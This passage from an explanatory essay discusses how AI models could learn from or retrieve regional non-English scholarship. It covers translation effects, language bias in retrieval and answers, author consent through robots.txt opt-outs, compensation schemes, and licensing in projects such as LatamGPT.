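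A single translated article may also have little effect. In the Persian experiment, facts with fewer than 1,000 English mentions hardly carried over to Persian, so one English version of the article might not help a farmer who asks in Indonesian. Training on both the original and the translation seems safer than replacing one with the other. A direct test would train three matching models, one on the originals, one on the translations and one on both, and ask each about the papers in both languages.

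### Searching instead of remembering

An assistant that searches the web can find a paper that was never in its training data. For a single obscure finding, this is probably better than training the model on the paper, because a search can give it the whole article. *Local Knowledge at a Price*, by vgaraujov, similarly argues that newer models will soon overtake LatamGPT, but that any model could search the regional text the project collected.

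The search system has to find the paper first, and it may rank papers partly by language. One way to measure this is to translate each foreign document into the language of the question and see how far it rises in the results. If the Kalimantan article climbs from 40th place to 5th once it is in English, its original language was lowering its rank. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) applied this method to a range of languages. Documents usually ranked lower when their language differed from that of the question, but English documents scored very well whatever the question's language. French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish documents also scored fairly well for questions in one another's languages. These results use raw scores, before a correction that the paper proposes.

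Even when a model receives the right document, the document's language can affect the answer. *MLAIRE* (2026) gave models either an English passage or a passage with the same meaning in the language of the question. Models given the passage in the question's language answered more accurately and were much more likely to reply in that language. An Indonesian article may therefore be more useful to an Indonesian reader than an English summary of it, even if the summary leaves nothing out.

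In the citation experiments by Ki and colleagues, models preferred English sources most strongly when the relevant page sat in the middle of the documents supplied, where models tend to miss things anyway. When the questions were in other languages, larger models were less affected by the language of the sources. The researchers also point out that human scholars tend to cite work in the language they are writing in, so this kind of tendency isn't unique to models.

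Developers can reduce the problem without retraining the model. *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025) proposes a method, DKM-RAG, that weakened the language preference and improved answers across a range of languages. A simpler approach would be to search separately in English and in the region's main languages, then give the model the best results from each.

Training on regional literature is still useful when a model can search. Finding and using Indonesian field trials requires some idea that they exist, the right Indonesian words for peat and lime, and the ability to judge whether a study is sound. Thousands of articles in the training data might help with this, though a single article would help very little. Search produced gains of only a few points in *MSQA*, which suggests that models still need background knowledge when they are given documents.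 And if a repository blocks all automated access, the assistant can't read the paper when it answers a question either.

### Authors who don't want their work used

Authors may not agree to have their text put back. Koyejo describes a long history of outsiders taking data from communities without benefiting them, and warns in Stanford's interview that data use can become exploitative. A researcher in Kalimantan might be glad for farmers to find the warning about peat, but object to a foreign company selling answers based on it without naming the journal.

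Fan and colleagues recommend that developers respect a refusal, because their own models lost so little general knowledge. With regional scholarship, though, the people of the region could lose the only source on a subject. That risk doesn't justify overriding a refusal, but it is a reason for developers to ask, and to offer terms that authors might accept, before they treat the text as expendable.

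The present system is bad at recording what authors want, because a website's robots.txt file usually reflects a decision by whoever runs the site or by the company whose software they use. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an estimate that publishing systems or search-optimisation tools generate at least 10% of these files. It also cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues, who found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 websites that contributed most text to three AI corpora, but on 3.4% of a random sample. A small journal without such rules may have no objection to AI training, or its editors may never have heard of the file.

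Opt-outs can also change which sources remain. According to another study cited there, 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If careful journals opt out more often than careless ones, a corpus that respects every opt-out could become less reliable as well as smaller.

Payment might persuade more authors to agree, and de la Rosa and colleagues suggest that their results could help design a compensation scheme. But if payment depended on measured improvement, novelists would get nothing. Fiction lowered the models' total score, even though training on it produced the most varied writing of any model in the experiment. A thesis on swampland rice would probably not change any score. A set fee for each work would be cruder, but it wouldn't penalise authors for writing about subjects that no test covers.

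The Norwegian project also shows that rights holders can dispute permission to use their text after a model has been trained on it. The researchers had planned to keep the models trained on protected books private but release the ones trained on the smaller corpus. After seeing the results, some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements covering some of the newspapers in that corpus. The team removed about a billion words and trained replacement models, which performed about as well as the originals.

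According to Koyejo, some communities now write licences that let contributors keep their rights while allowing AI development, and others build their own models. Such a licence could require credit, restrict commercial use or give the community a share of the income. These terms are easier to enforce for search than for training. A search index can link to an article and delete it on request, but a developer can't easily remove one article's influence from a finished model.

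LatamGPT's corpus contains roughly 230 billion words from sources that agreed to take part, which shows that a project can gather text with permission on a large scale. In October 2026 Microsoft agreed to give the project $250,000 in computing credits, but TeleSemana notes that the agreement doesn't specify the terms on which other people may use, modify or build on the model.
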